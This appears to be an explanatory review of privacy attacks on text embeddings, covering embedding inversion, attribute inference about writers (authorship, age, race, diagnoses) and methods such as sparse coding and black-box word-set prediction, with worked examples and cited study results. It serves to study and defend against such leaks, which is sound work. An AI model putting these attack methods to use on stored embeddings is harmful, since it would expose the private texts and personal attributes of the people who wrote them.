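# Recovering Text and Personal Attributes from Text Embeddings

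## What is a text embedding, and who might try to read one?

A text embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that a machine-learning model computes from a word, sentence or longer passage. The model, called an encoder, gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings, so a computer can compare meanings by doing arithmetic. Search engines use embeddings to find documents that answer a question in different words from the user's. Other programs use them to sort messages by topic, spot duplicates or find the right page of a manual for a chatbot. In their survey of the field, *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted at least 150 encoders released in recent years.

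People can't read an embedding by looking at it, and many organisations treat that as a form of protection. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, describe a common assumption that an embedding keeps the meaning of a text but discards its wording, which would make the text impossible to rebuild. They add that an organisation that stores only embeddings to comply with data-minimisation policies may be keeping recoverable text without knowing it. Song and Raghunathan (2020) had already recovered words from embeddings in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*.

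### From text to one vector

The simplest kind of text embedding is a word embedding, a look-up table with one row of numbers, or vector, for each word in a vocabulary. Programs such as Word2Vec and GloVe compute these vectors from which words occur near one another in a large body of text, so "doctor" and "physician" end up with similar vectors. Each word has only one row, so "bank" has the same vector whether the text is about rivers or money. Anyone with a copy of the table can recover a word from its vector by finding the matching row.

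Sentence embeddings, which can also represent paragraphs and documents, take more steps to compute. Given the sentence "Anna told her doctor about the pain on Monday", the encoder first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word usually stays whole, while a rare surname may be split into several pieces. The encoder then looks up a starting vector for each token and passes all the vectors through a neural network. This network is now nearly always a transformer, the design also used in chatbots. Its layers mix information between tokens. The output is still one vector per token, but the vector for "pain" now also depends on "doctor" and "Anna".

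The encoder then has to turn these vectors into one, a step called pooling. Zhang and colleagues write the common methods as a single weighted sum, x = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + αₙxₙ, where xᵢ is the vector of token i and the weights α depend on the method:

- Mean pooling gives every token the same weight, 1/n.
- First-token pooling puts all the weight on a special token at the start of the text. It suits encoders like BERT, a 2018 language model in which every token draws on every other.
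- Last-token pooling puts all the weight at the end. It suits models of the GPT type, where each token draws only on the ones before it and the last is therefore the only one with the whole text behind it.

Pooling methods have changed with the underlying models. The GTE series of encoders used mean pooling in 2023, when its developers built it on BERT, and last-token pooling in 2025, when they built it on the language model Qwen3.

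In principle, averaging token vectors can give different texts the same embedding. For example, two tokens with the vectors (1, 5) and (5, 3) average to (3, 4), and so do two tokens at (2, 4) and (4, 4). Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, measured how often something close to this happens. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and is high when two texts have nearly the same average but differently spread token vectors. Over 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts, plain BERT averaged 0.396, while GTE-base, which starts from BERT and adds training for embeddings, averaged 0.018. Such training did not always lower the score. The encoder all-MiniLM-L12-v2 scored 0.313, slightly worse than the 0.242 of the model it came from. Hara and colleagues attribute the low scores to token vectors that lie close together within each text, so averaging them loses little information. They were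 not studying privacy, but their result removes one reason to expect that pooling makes a text unrecoverable.

An embedding is also large enough to hold a short text, though that doesn't show what an encoder actually keeps. The encoders that Elaasar and Lopes tested return 768, 1,024 or 1,536 numbers. At the usual four bytes each, 1,536 numbers take up 6,144 bytes, more than a hundred times as much as the 45-character sentence about Anna. A long document can take up more space than its embedding. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Choi and Duerig, 2026) introduced Google's current encoder, which accepts up to 8,192 tokens of text and returns 3,072 numbers by default. At roughly four characters a token, a text of that length is larger than its embedding.

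### Cosine similarity and contrastive training

Most applications compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which measures whether two vectors point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and the bottom multiplies the lengths of the two vectors. Suppose an encoder returned only two numbers per text, and gave "My knee hurts" the vector (3, 4), "I have a sore leg" (4, 3) and "The invoice is overdue" (4, −3). Each vector has length 5, because 3² + 4² = 25. The two leg complaints have a similarity of (3×4 + 4×3) / 25 = 0.96, while the knee and invoice sentences have a similarity of (3×4 − 4×3) / 25 = 0. Cosine similarity ranges from −1 to 1, and doubling every number in a vector doesn't change it. It is therefore standard practice to rescale embeddings to length 1, which turns (3, 4) into (0.6, 0.8)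 and reduces the cosine to the top of the fraction.

Encoders learn this geometry through contrastive training. Developers collect millions or billions of pairs of related texts, such as a question and its answer or the title and body of a web page, and adjust the encoder so that each text's embedding becomes more similar to its partner's than to those of a batch of unrelated texts. The standard objective does not penalise the encoder for keeping names, dates or exact wording, which often help to tell one text from another.

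### Where embeddings leave their owner's hands

The operator of a hosted vector database is the clearest example of someone who might try to read embeddings. A vector database stores embeddings and finds the ones nearest to a query, and many companies rent this service instead of running it themselves. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes an arrangement in which the customer sends the service only embeddings. The service returns the index number of the best match, and the customer looks up the document on its own systems. This raises the question of whether the service could rebuild the documents from the embeddings.

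Not every customer works this way. Pinecone, one of the larger providers, also accepts the text itself and computes the embeddings. Even its guide for customers who compute their own, *Bring your own vectors*, uses sample records that include the plain sentence with the vector. An intruder who reached such records could read the text directly. UpGuard (2025), a security company, found 1,170 internet-accessible databases running the open-source program Chroma, and 406 of them returned data without a login. Chroma typically stores its documents as ordinary strings and requires a password only if the operator turns that on. Most of the open databases held little of interest, though one appeared to contain customer-support chat logs. Embedding inversion, the recovery of a text from its embedding, adds a danger only where the owner has kept the text somewhere else, and owners who do so tend to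 be more careful.

Much of this storage serves retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds the stored passages nearest to a user's question and inserts them into a language model's prompt. The encoded passages can come from company files, medical notes and support tickets. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of attacks on such systems, treats inversion as a direct threat to the confidentiality of their databases. OWASP (2026), an organisation that publishes guidance on software security, ranks "vector and embedding weaknesses" ninth among the ten main risks to applications built on language models, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. A companion article in SC Media says this category also includes poor access control and leaks between customers who share a database.

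A phone or laptop may also compute an embedding itself and send that to a server in place of the text. In *As We May Search*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and colleagues (2026) propose this for searching remote collections. They tried it on 285 sensitive legal and medical queries, sending 384 numbers for each. Search quality was 99.9% of that with raw text, and they report that no words left the device and that none of 708 sensitive entities could be reconstructed. No words left the device because the system is designed to send only embeddings, but the reconstruction result holds only for the recovery methods they tried, and they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that sending embeddings carries risks. By contrast, the system model in *Privacy-Preserving LLM Embedding Transmission for End-Cloud Collaboration* (2025) assumes that the cloud service can infer private information from the embeddings it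 receives, and *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (2026) assumes that neither of its two servers can be trusted with a user's text or its embedding.

Researchers publish embeddings too. The GDELT Project's *Announcing The Global Similarity Graph Television News Sentence Embeddings* presents a database with 512 numbers for each sentence of captions from American and British television news. Nielsen (2023), in *sts_bert_microsoft-mpnet-base Yahoo Answers small embeddings*, released vectors for a tenth of the posts in a large question-and-answer collection and named the model on which the encoder is based. The captions were broadcast and the posts are public, so neither release exposes private text, but a dataset of private messages in the same format could.

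Elaasar and Lopes add some less visible places where embeddings can be found: memory caches, traffic between the components of a large application, and stolen storage. People disagree about whether the law treats these embeddings as personal data.

### What an attacker has, and what an attacker wants

The attacker might be the operator of a hosted database, an intruder, an employee with too much access or someone who downloaded a dataset. Each starts with a set of target vectors, which are embeddings of texts the attacker has not seen. Elaasar and Lopes assume a passive attacker, who has the vectors, knows which encoder produced them and does not interfere with the system under attack.

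What else the attacker can do depends on their access to the encoder. With white-box access, the attacker has the encoder's architecture and all its parameters, and can calculate how a small change in the input would change the output. Anyone can get this access to the many encoders that developers offer for download. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit texts and read the resulting vectors, as any customer of a commercial embedding service can.

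Black-box access lets an attacker create training data. The attacker submits auxiliary data, meaning any texts they already have, such as web pages or public reviews, to the encoder and pairs each text with the vector it returns. A model trained on these pairs can learn to recover texts from their vectors. Morris and colleagues put the cost of embedding five million documents of 70 tokens each at $35 in 2023.

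If the encoder is private and accepts no queries from outsiders, the attacker has to find existing pairs of texts and embeddings. A breach might expose some documents along with their embeddings, and the attacker could use those to read other vectors from the same encoder. *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024) studies this situation, in one case with a leaked set of 4,000 clinical notes. Public releases can also supply pairs. The posts behind Nielsen's vectors are available, so anyone can match them to the vectors.

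Song and Raghunathan's classification of attackers' goals is still useful. In embedding inversion, the attacker wants the words, either as an unordered collection or as the full text. In attribute inference, the attacker wants a fact about the text or its writer, such as who wrote it, and may not care about the wording. Any text can serve as auxiliary data for practising inversion, but attribute inference needs examples labelled with the attribute, which are usually harder to get. In membership inference, the attacker wants to know whether a particular text was used to train the encoder. This concerns the privacy of the training data, not of the texts that users later submit.

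### How researchers score a reconstruction

Suppose an attacker has the embedding of "Anna told her doctor about the pain on Monday" and reconstructs the sentence as "Anna told her doctor on Monday about the rash". Four common measures give quite different scores for this reconstruction. Each word counts as one token in these calculations.

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Whether the whole text is right | No |
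| Token F1 | Shared words, in any order | 0.89 |
| ROUGE-L | Shared words in the same order | 0.67 |
| BLEU | Shared runs of one to four words | 40 out of 100 |

Exact match is a yes-or-no result for one text and a percentage over many. Some versions are stricter than others. Elaasar and Lopes ignore capitalization and surrounding spaces, so "anna told her doctor…" would count as a match if the rest were right.

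Token F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of reconstructed words that occur in the original, and recall is the share of original words that occur in the reconstruction. Here only "rash" is wrong and only "pain" is missing, so precision, recall and F1 are all 8/9.

ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Here that series is "Anna told her doctor about the", six of the nine words in each text, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.67.

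BLEU measures how many of the reconstruction's words and runs of neighbouring words also occur in the original. Here, 8 of 9 single words do, along with 5 of 8 two-word runs, 2 of 7 three-word runs and 1 of 6 four-word runs. The fourth root of the product of these fractions is 0.40, or 40 on the usual scale. BLEU also lowers the score of a reconstruction that is shorter than the original, but this one is not. When researchers report BLEU for a whole collection, they may pool the counts over all texts, as Elaasar and Lopes do, and the result can differ from an average of separate scores.

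All four measures give every word equal weight. The attacker in the example recovers the patient, the doctor and the day but gets the complaint wrong, and "rash" for "pain" is penalized no more than "a" for "the" would be in the same place. A reconstruction can also fail on exact match and still reveal everything important. Some researchers therefore count recovered names or medical terms separately.

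Morris and colleagues also report the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original text and the reconstruction. This is the only one of the five scores that an attacker who can query the encoder can compute without knowing the original text.

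## How can an attacker infer facts about a writer from an embedding?

Attribute inference is ordinary classification with an embedding as the input. Suppose an attacker has the embeddings of some anonymous forum posts and wants to know which writers are teenagers. The procedure that Song and Raghunathan set out has four steps:

1. Collect auxiliary texts labelled with the attribute, such as public posts whose writers give their age.
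2. Submit each text to the victim encoder and store the vector it returns next to the label.
3. Train a classifier to predict the label from the vector.
4. Run the classifier on the target vectors.

The classifier can be very simple. A linear classifier has a list of weights w and a constant b for each possible answer. It scores each answer as w · x + b for an embedding x and picks the one with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights until the classifier labels most of the training examples correctly. The attacker needs only black-box access to the encoder. Without it, they may still be able to translate the target vectors into those of an encoder they can query.

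A classifier can infer an attribute that the text doesn't state. For example, a post about mock exams and a lift home from a parent suggests that the writer is a teenager. An encoder that gives similar vectors to texts on similar subjects will place many such posts near one another, so the classifier only has to learn that teenagers' posts are common in that region. The encoder doesn't need to represent age itself. Relying on similar subjects also causes mistakes, because a teacher's post about the exams may have a similar vector.

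### Identifying authors from single sentences

Song and Raghunathan tested the procedure on authorship, using sentences from BookCorpus, a collection of 14,000 books. They trained two encoders on 40 million sentences from half of the books and drew the authors to be identified from the other half. In each run the attacker had to choose among 100, 200, 400 or 800 authors, with 10 to 50 labelled sentences from each. The targets were 250 other sentences per author. They kept the labelled sets small because, with plenty of labelled text, the task becomes ordinary supervised learning and an attacker gains much less from an encoder trained on other data.

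The researchers measured top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the true author is among the classifier's five best guesses. Random guessing would succeed 5% of the time with 100 authors and about 0.6% with 800. For comparison, they trained TextCNN, a small neural network previously used for stylometry (identifying authors by their writing habits), on the raw labelled sentences. They also tried two existing encoders, Skip-thought and InferSent. They used a linear classifier for all the embeddings and averaged each result over five runs with different authors.

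Song and Raghunathan's own encoders performed best in every setting, with a reported improvement of 1.5 to 3 times over the earlier stylometry methods and the other kinds of embedding. Skip-thought and InferSent also outperformed TextCNN, but this advantage shrank as the number of labelled sentences grew.

This is strong evidence that a few dozen examples can be enough to narrow down an author, but weaker evidence about writing style. The labelled and target sentences were different but could come from the same novel, in which case a character's name or a setting would help identify the author. The comparison with TextCNN also favoured the encoders in one respect, because they had already learned from millions of sentences, while TextCNN had to learn everything from at most 50 per author.

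### Does contrastive training explain the result?

Song and Raghunathan's explanation is that their encoders had been trained, in effect, to group sentences by source. Both were dual encoders, which learn from pairs of neighbouring sentences. Given a sentence a, the training objective raises the probability of picking its true neighbour b out of a set that also contains 800 other sentences:

P(b | a) = exp(Φ(a) · Φ(b)) / Σ exp(Φ(a) · Φ(x))

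Here Φ is the encoder, and the sum runs over b and the 800 alternatives. Neighbouring sentences usually have the same author, and most of the alternatives come from other books. Anything that distinguishes one author from another therefore helps the encoder pick the right neighbour, even without author labels.

The two weaker encoders fit this account. InferSent learned from labelled pairs of sentences to decide whether one followed logically from the other, a task in which authorship was no use. Skip-thought learned from neighbouring sentences, but it had to generate them word by word, not distinguish them from sentences in other books. The encoders also differed in design and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training objective.

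*STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026), a much larger comparison, tested 40 models on tasks that depend on style. Its results suggest that the choice of training pairs matters more than contrastive training itself. In the authorship retrieval task, a model is given a text and must find others by the same writer in a large pool. The score is the average of 1/rank, multiplied by 100, where rank is the position of the first correct text. A model would score 100 if that text always came first and 50 if it always came second.

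| Model | How it was made | Authorship retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| LUAR-CRUD | Contrastive training on texts by the same author | 77.6 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | Language model with no embedding training | 63.2 |
| TF-IDF n-grams | Weighted counts of short sequences, no neural network | 51.0 |
| E5-large-v2 | Training to match texts by meaning | 49.9 |
| Function words | Counts of words such as "the" and "you" | 43.1 |
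| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Training to match texts by meaning | 35.2 |

E5 and Qwen3-Embedding, the sort of encoders a company would use for search today, did worse than counting short sequences. Qwen3-Embedding did worse even than counting function words. This is probably because the two texts in each of their training pairs, such as a question and its answer, often have different authors, so writing habits help little in matching them. The texts in LUAR-CRUD's training pairs always have the same author. Its lead may be somewhat inflated, since Rivera Soto and colleagues warn that developers commonly train and test style encoders on similar datasets.

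An attacker might still succeed against a search encoder despite these scores. The retrieval test compares embeddings as they are, while a trained classifier can give more weight to the few directions that carry information about the author. Rivera Soto and colleagues trained linear classifiers to recover linguistic features, dividing each numerical feature into five equally common levels. Average accuracy was 43% for Qwen3-Embedding and 49% for E5, while chance is 20% for a five-level feature. Both embeddings therefore retain some information about style, though less than simple sequence counts, which reached 56%.

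Search encoders can also keep information about a text's origin without being trained to. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) found that the similarity between two document embeddings partly reflects the source and language of the texts. Removing that information improved document matching and clustering for every encoder and task they tried. An attacker could use it to guess which organisation or website a text came from.

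Embeddings built for style need far fewer examples. In *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution*, Habib, Adewumi and colleagues (2026) allowed one writing sample for each candidate blogger. They used LISA, an encoder that produces 768 numbers, each of which estimates how likely a text is to have a describable trait, such as simple language or a negative tone. Matching LISA vectors in two stages worked better overall than prompting any of three open language models to compare the texts. The owner of a database of vectors like these should treat it as a collection of writing profiles.

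### Keywords, names and diagnoses: two early studies

Song and Raghunathan contrast their approach with that of Pan and colleagues, who also studied the privacy risks of general-purpose language models in 2020 but concentrated on texts with a known structure. Pan and colleagues tested eight models on four kinds of sensitive text. One attack reconstructed strings with a fixed format, such as identity numbers, which can contain a date of birth. The other used a classifier to decide which of a set of keywords a text contained. An attacker with almost no prior knowledge identified the site of a patient's disease about 75% of the time from BERT embeddings of patients' descriptions of their illness. These attacks could find a fact only if it was in the original text, so they are closer to embedding inversion than to guessing a writer's age.

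Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2020) studied a different kind of release in *Exploring the Privacy-Preserving Properties of Word Embeddings*. Hospitals and researchers sometimes want to publish a table of word embeddings trained on clinical notes. The table doesn't contain the notes, but it can contain patients' names, because software that strips names from notes always misses a few.

To imitate this, Abdalla and colleagues took 400,000 consultation notes whose real names had already been replaced with substitutes, treated the substitutes as real and deleted 99% of them. That left 1,054 separate first names and surnames from 650 full names. They then trained word embeddings on the notes and paired the names whose vectors were closest, expecting the parts of one person's name to occur near the same words. Of the 600 closest pairs, as many as 411 were true full names. The result depended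 heavily on how many neighbouring words the training method considered. Skipgram, which produced the 411 true names, produced only 51 when it considered one word on each side.

Linking the names to diagnoses was much harder. For up to 449 of 638 patients, the distances from the name to the patient's own diagnoses differed significantly from the distances to other diagnoses. The patient's own diagnoses were farther away, which Abdalla and colleagues had not expected and could only tentatively explain. When they used this difference in an attack on 30 randomly chosen diagnoses, the best first guess was right 8% of the time, and the best set of five guesses contained the right answer 15% of the time. They describe the actual risk as small and estimate that an attacker could tie a full name to a diagnosis for 0.02% to 0.15% of patients.

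Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, because most current systems store a vector for a whole passage and encoders have changed a great deal since BERT. But they still show that a real signal can tell an attacker very little about any one person. The difference was statistically significant for 449 patients, yet the first guess was right 8% of the time.

### Race and age from recent models

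Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, measured how well an attacker could infer a patient's recorded race from vectors that a hospital's summarisation system might store. They gave discharge notes to Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, and saved two vectors for each note, the last token's vector and the average of the vectors for all tokens in the prompt. Dedicated encoders use the same two methods, called last-token pooling and mean pooling, though Llama is not a dedicated encoder. The prompts left out the database field for race, but the notes could still contain clues.

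A linear classifier trained on 20,000 labelled notes then assigned each of 2,500 notes from other patients to one of five groups. The groups were the same size, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The classifier was right about 23% of the time using the last-token vector and about 32% using the average. In a similar test, the average was highly predictive of recorded gender, which is less surprising because clinical notes often say "he" or "she".

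The attacker identifies race correctly for about 32 patients in 100 instead of 20, and needs thousands of labelled notes from each group to do so. This attack is much weaker than Song and Raghunathan's, although race is also harder to infer from a discharge note than authorship is from a novel. The difference between the two vectors matters in practice because testing one gives little information about the other, even when both come from the same model and the same note.

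*Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines the recurrent state of certain language models, a fixed-size set of numbers that carries information from earlier in a conversation. This state isn't a text embedding, but it raises the same problem. Classifiers trained on texts by some synthetic authors could infer personal attributes, such as age, of other synthetic authors they had not seen. Real people's writing may give less consistent clues.

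### When does a correct guess count as a leak?

Fu and colleagues count a prediction as disclosure only if it beats a baseline that uses no information about the target, and only for people who were absent from training. This is a sensible minimum. If 80% of a forum's users are men, an attacker can be right 80% of the time by always guessing "man", so a classifier that uses embeddings and reaches 81% accuracy adds almost nothing. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by making their groups equal in size, but their 32% result can't be applied to a real hospital, where group sizes differ.

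Accuracy is still more misleading when an attribute is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 writers have a certain illness, and a classifier correctly labels 90% of those with the illness and 90% of those without it. It will flag 18 writers who are ill and 98 who are healthy, so a flagged writer has a 16% chance of having the illness. The embeddings have certainly revealed something, since that is about eight times the 2% chance the attacker started with, but most of the flagged writers are healthy.

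A classifier may also beat the base rate partly by recognizing what a writer usually writes about. *STEB* includes tests of whether two passages have the same author, where a score of 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. LUAR-CRUD scored 86.6 when the topic could help and 61.2 when it could not, so much of the apparent ability to recognize authors may depend on topic. This may not matter to an attacker as long as the target keeps to the same subjects, but the attack will get worse if the target changes subject.

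A classifier trained on ordinary text to infer age can likewise do well on average by measuring formality, since older people often do write more formally, as *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) notes. It will then misjudge a teenager who writes formally. The study tested six leading language models on texts of this kind, giving them the words rather than embeddings, and documents how they misjudged the writers' ages. I would still call such an inference a leak when it works on new people, since a correct guess about someone's age is just as intrusive when it is based on a correlation. But a wrong guess may harm someone whom the correlation doesn't fit.

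### Could the attacker read the same fact in the text?

An embedding can't contain more information about its writer than the text does, because the encoder computes it from the text alone. In information theory, this is written I(A; Φ(X)) ≤ I(A; X), where X is the text, Φ is the encoder, and I(A; X) is the amount X reveals about an attribute A. Song and Raghunathan's encoders beat TextCNN because they made the clues easier to find with few examples, and an attacker who had the sentences could have used the same encoders. The same reasoning applies to a small test in which LUAR-CRUD ranked the right author first 83% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2, which worked from the texts.

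Liu and colleagues partly checked this point. A classifier inferred recorded race about 30% of the time from the generated summaries and did about as well with the original human-written ones, so the clues were in the wording and were not peculiar to the vectors. Because a summary is shorter than the note behind it, these figures don't show how much a classifier could learn from the full note.

Attribute inference from embeddings thus adds a risk mainly where the attacker has the vectors but not the text. The biggest change since 2020 is how easy it has become to infer attributes from the text itself. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) describes the now-standard method of pasting the text into a prompt and asking a language model for the writer's age, location or gender. This requires no labelled examples or training. In *Large-scale online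 deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) went further and matched pseudonymous profiles to each other and to real people. They used embeddings only to find likely candidates, then used a language model to compare the texts.

An attacker who has only vectors still needs labelled examples embedded with the same encoder. There is little direct evidence of how well the attack works on commercial encoders. Elaasar and Lopes reconstructed texts from OpenAI and Mistral embeddings, but they caution that their results don't establish how often sensitive attributes can be recovered. Their work suggests that an attacker could avoid the need for labels by reconstructing the text first and then asking a language model about its writer.

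## How were words and sentences first recovered from embeddings?

To look up a single word vector y in a public table of word embeddings, an attacker can measure its distance to every row and take the word with the nearest one. Qu, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Language Understanding with Privacy-Preserving BERT*, write this nearest-neighbour search as

ŵ = argmin ‖y − φ(w)‖

Here φ(w) is the table's vector for the word w, and argmin picks the word in the vocabulary with the smallest distance. Qu and colleagues use this search in a privacy scheme to turn a noisy vector back into a word. They note that the search is usually fast because the vocabulary often fits in a computer's memory. An attacker benefits from the same speed.

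The search can succeed even without an exact match. *Protecting Privacy in Classifiers by Token Manipulation* (2024) tested schemes that replace the tokens in a movie review with others that have similar vectors. The attacker listed the five tokens nearest to each replacement. The list contained the original token about 75% of the time when the alterations were light, and 18% of the time at a stronger setting.

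Nobody can build such a table for sentences, because ten tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 can form about 6 × 10⁴⁴ sequences, too many to embed in advance. Recovery first succeeded on the simplest kind of sentence embedding, a plain sum or average of word vectors.

### Finding the words behind an average

White, Togneri and colleagues believed they were the first to recover words from the sum of their embeddings (*Generating Bags of Words from the Sums of their Word Embeddings*, 2016). They used a greedy algorithm, which makes the choice that looks best at each step. They proved that finding the best set of words is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

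Sparse coding avoids testing sets of words one by one. It gives every word in the vocabulary a weight and adjusts all the weights together to minimise

‖Vᵀz − y‖² + λ‖z‖₁, with every weight zⱼ ≥ 0

The rows of V are the word vectors, z is the list of weights and y is the observed average. The first term is the squared error between the weighted sum of word vectors and y. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the weights' absolute values multiplied by a constant λ. It tends to push most weights to exactly zero, which suits a text that uses only a few words in the vocabulary. The weights can't be negative because a word either contributes to an average or is absent from it.

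Suppose the vocabulary has four words:

| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| doctor | (1, 0, 0) |
| Monday | (0, 1, 0) |
| pain | (0, 0, 1) |
| appointment | (1, 1, 0) |

The attacker observes the average (0.5, 0, 0.5). "Monday" and "appointment" must be absent, because both have a positive second number and giving either one any weight would make the second number of the sum positive. That leaves "doctor" and "pain", each with a weight of 0.5. If negative weights were possible, half of "appointment" minus half of "Monday" plus half of "pain" would produce the same average. The L1 penalty also counts against that solution because its weights have a total size of 1.5 instead of 1. The penalty shrinks the correct weights slightly, to 0.45 each when λ = 0.1, and the attacker keeps every word whose weight exceeds a small threshold.

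The method can also fail in this vocabulary. The average of "doctor" and "Monday" is (0.5, 0.5, 0), which is half of "appointment". The algorithm penalizes total weight, so it returns "appointment" with a weight of 0.5 instead of the two true words, whose weights add up to 1.

In *A Compressed Sensing View of Unsupervised Text Embeddings, Bag-of-n-Grams, and LSTMs*, Arora, Khodak and colleagues (2018) worked out when recovery succeeds for a closely related method that requires an exact match and minimises the total weight. For recovery to succeed, a flat surface must pass through the vectors of the text's words, with the origin and all other word vectors on one side. For "doctor" and "pain", the plane x − y + z = 1 does this. No plane does it for "doctor" and "Monday", because "appointment" lies on the opposite side from the origin.

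Arora and colleagues found that trained word vectors did better than random vectors on this test when the words came from ordinary text, even though words with similar meanings lie close together and are easy to confuse. On movie reviews, trained vectors needed about half as many dimensions as random vectors for near-perfect recovery. They did worse than random vectors when the words were a random collection. Training places words that often occur together near one another, which makes it easier to separate the words of a real text from the rest of the vocabulary, given the sum of their vectors.

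Nearest-neighbour search is much weaker on averages. Summers-Stay, Sutor and Li (2018), in *Representing Sets as Summed Semantic Vectors*, compared three methods on averages of 300-number vectors from a dictionary of 100,000 words. Searching for the average's nearest neighbours recovered two words, sparse coding with one fixed penalty recovered five, and their own method recovered 36. Their method runs sparse coding over a range of penalties, collects the words that receive weight, keeps at most as many words as the vector has numbers, and solves the remaining equations exactly. Recovery still worked with some noise in the average, which matters for an attacker who can only estimate it.

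### White-box attacks on neural encoders

Sparse coding can't be applied directly to an encoder such as BERT, because the vectors the encoder averages depend on the surrounding words. Song and Raghunathan tried two white-box attacks on such encoders to recover the words without their order.

The first searches for a text x̂ whose embedding matches the target, by minimising ‖Φ(x̂) − Φ(x*)‖², where Φ is the encoder and x* is the secret text. With white-box access the attacker could reduce this distance through a series of small changes to the input, but there is nothing halfway between "pain" and "rash" in a vocabulary. Song and Raghunathan therefore replaced the choice of one word at each position with a blend of all of them:

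v̂ᵢ = Vᵀ · softmax(zᵢ / T)

The list zᵢ holds a score for every word at position i. The softmax function turns these scores into positive shares that add up to 1, and v̂ᵢ is the average of the word vectors weighted by those shares. Lowering the temperature T moves this average closer to the vector of the top-scoring word. If there were only two words, with scores of 1.0 and 0.9, their shares would be 52% and 48% at T = 1, but 88% and 12% at T = 0.05, the value used in the attack. The attacker adjusts the scores until the sentence built from these averages has an embedding close to the target, then takes the top-scoring word at each position.

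This worked moderately well on the two encoders that Song and Raghunathan trained themselves, but hardly at all on BERT. They suggest that the upper layers of a deep model are more abstract, so the search may settle on synonyms or related words that produce nearly the same embedding as the original text.

Their second attack first estimates a representation of the text from lower in the network, the average of its word vectors. To learn how to do this, the attacker runs auxiliary texts through the encoder and records each one's final embedding and average word vector. From these pairs, the attacker fits a linear map M, a table of multipliers that turns a final embedding into an estimate of the average. The attacker then applies M to the target embedding and uses sparse coding to find the words behind the result. For BERT, using M raised F1 from 0.01 to 0.50. BERT's final embedding evidently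 still contained much of the information about individual words, in a form that a linear map could extract.

### Black-box attacks that predict a set of words

For black-box access to the embedding model, Song and Raghunathan trained models to predict a set of words directly from an embedding, using auxiliary texts paired with their embeddings.

Their simpler model uses multi-label classification, with one yes-or-no classifier for each word in the vocabulary. Training minimises

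L = −Σ [y_w log ŷ_w + (1 − y_w) log(1 − ŷ_w)]

where the sum runs over the vocabulary, y_w is 1 if the word w is in the text and 0 if it isn't, and ŷ_w is the predicted probability that it is. If "doctor" is in the text, a prediction of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss and a prediction of 0.1 adds 2.30. The classifiers make their predictions independently, so finding "doctor" does nothing to make "pain" more likely.

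Multi-set prediction instead picks words one at a time with a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from each step to the next. Its loss is

L = Σᵢ (1/|Wᵢ|) Σ −log P(w | words already chosen, Φ(x))

Here Wᵢ is the set of words still to be found at step i, |Wᵢ| is its size, and the inner sum runs over the words in it. For "Anna told her doctor", any of the four words is a correct first choice, and if the network picks "doctor", the other three remain. The network can therefore start with the words that are easiest to read from the embedding and use them to predict the others.

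Song and Raghunathan tested all four attacks on the embeddings of 100,000 sentences from novels in BookCorpus. The table gives F1 scores when the attacks that needed auxiliary data used 200,000 other BookCorpus sentences. Of the encoders, the researchers trained only the LSTM (a type of recurrent network) and the small transformer themselves. ALBERT is a more compact version of BERT.

| Encoder | White-box, direct search | White-box, map and sparse coding | Black-box, multi-label | Black-box, multi-set |
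|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Transformer | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| BERT | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| ALBERT | 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

Multi-set prediction, which needs only black-box access, beat both white-box attacks on three of the four encoders. The difference probably comes more from the attack methods than from the level of access, since a recurrent network can learn relationships that a linear map can't. Still, keeping an encoder's parameters secret gave little protection if outsiders could query it.

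On ALBERT embeddings, 96% of the words the multi-label attacker predicted were correct, but it found only 49% of the words in the text. Multi-set prediction found 72% of the words, and 77% of its predictions were correct.

When the attacker used 800,000 Wikipedia sentences as auxiliary data instead of text from novels, the multi-set scores on novels fell by less than 0.05 for every encoder. *Privacy-Preserving Text Classification on BERT Embeddings with Homomorphic Encryption* (2022) later used the black-box attack as a test on SNIPS, a collection of commands to voice assistants, and reported an F1 of 0.68 for unprotected embeddings.

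### From a set of words to a sentence

A set of words doesn't record word order, so it can't distinguish "Alice likes Bob" from "Bob likes Alice", as Li, Xu and Song (2023) point out in *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect*. Their more serious complaint is that the recovered words are mostly stop words, such as "the" and "to", which reveal almost nothing. Given an embedding of "I love playing the cello! It relaxes me!", multi-set prediction returned "love" and "like" along with words such as "the", "and" and "my", but no instrument.

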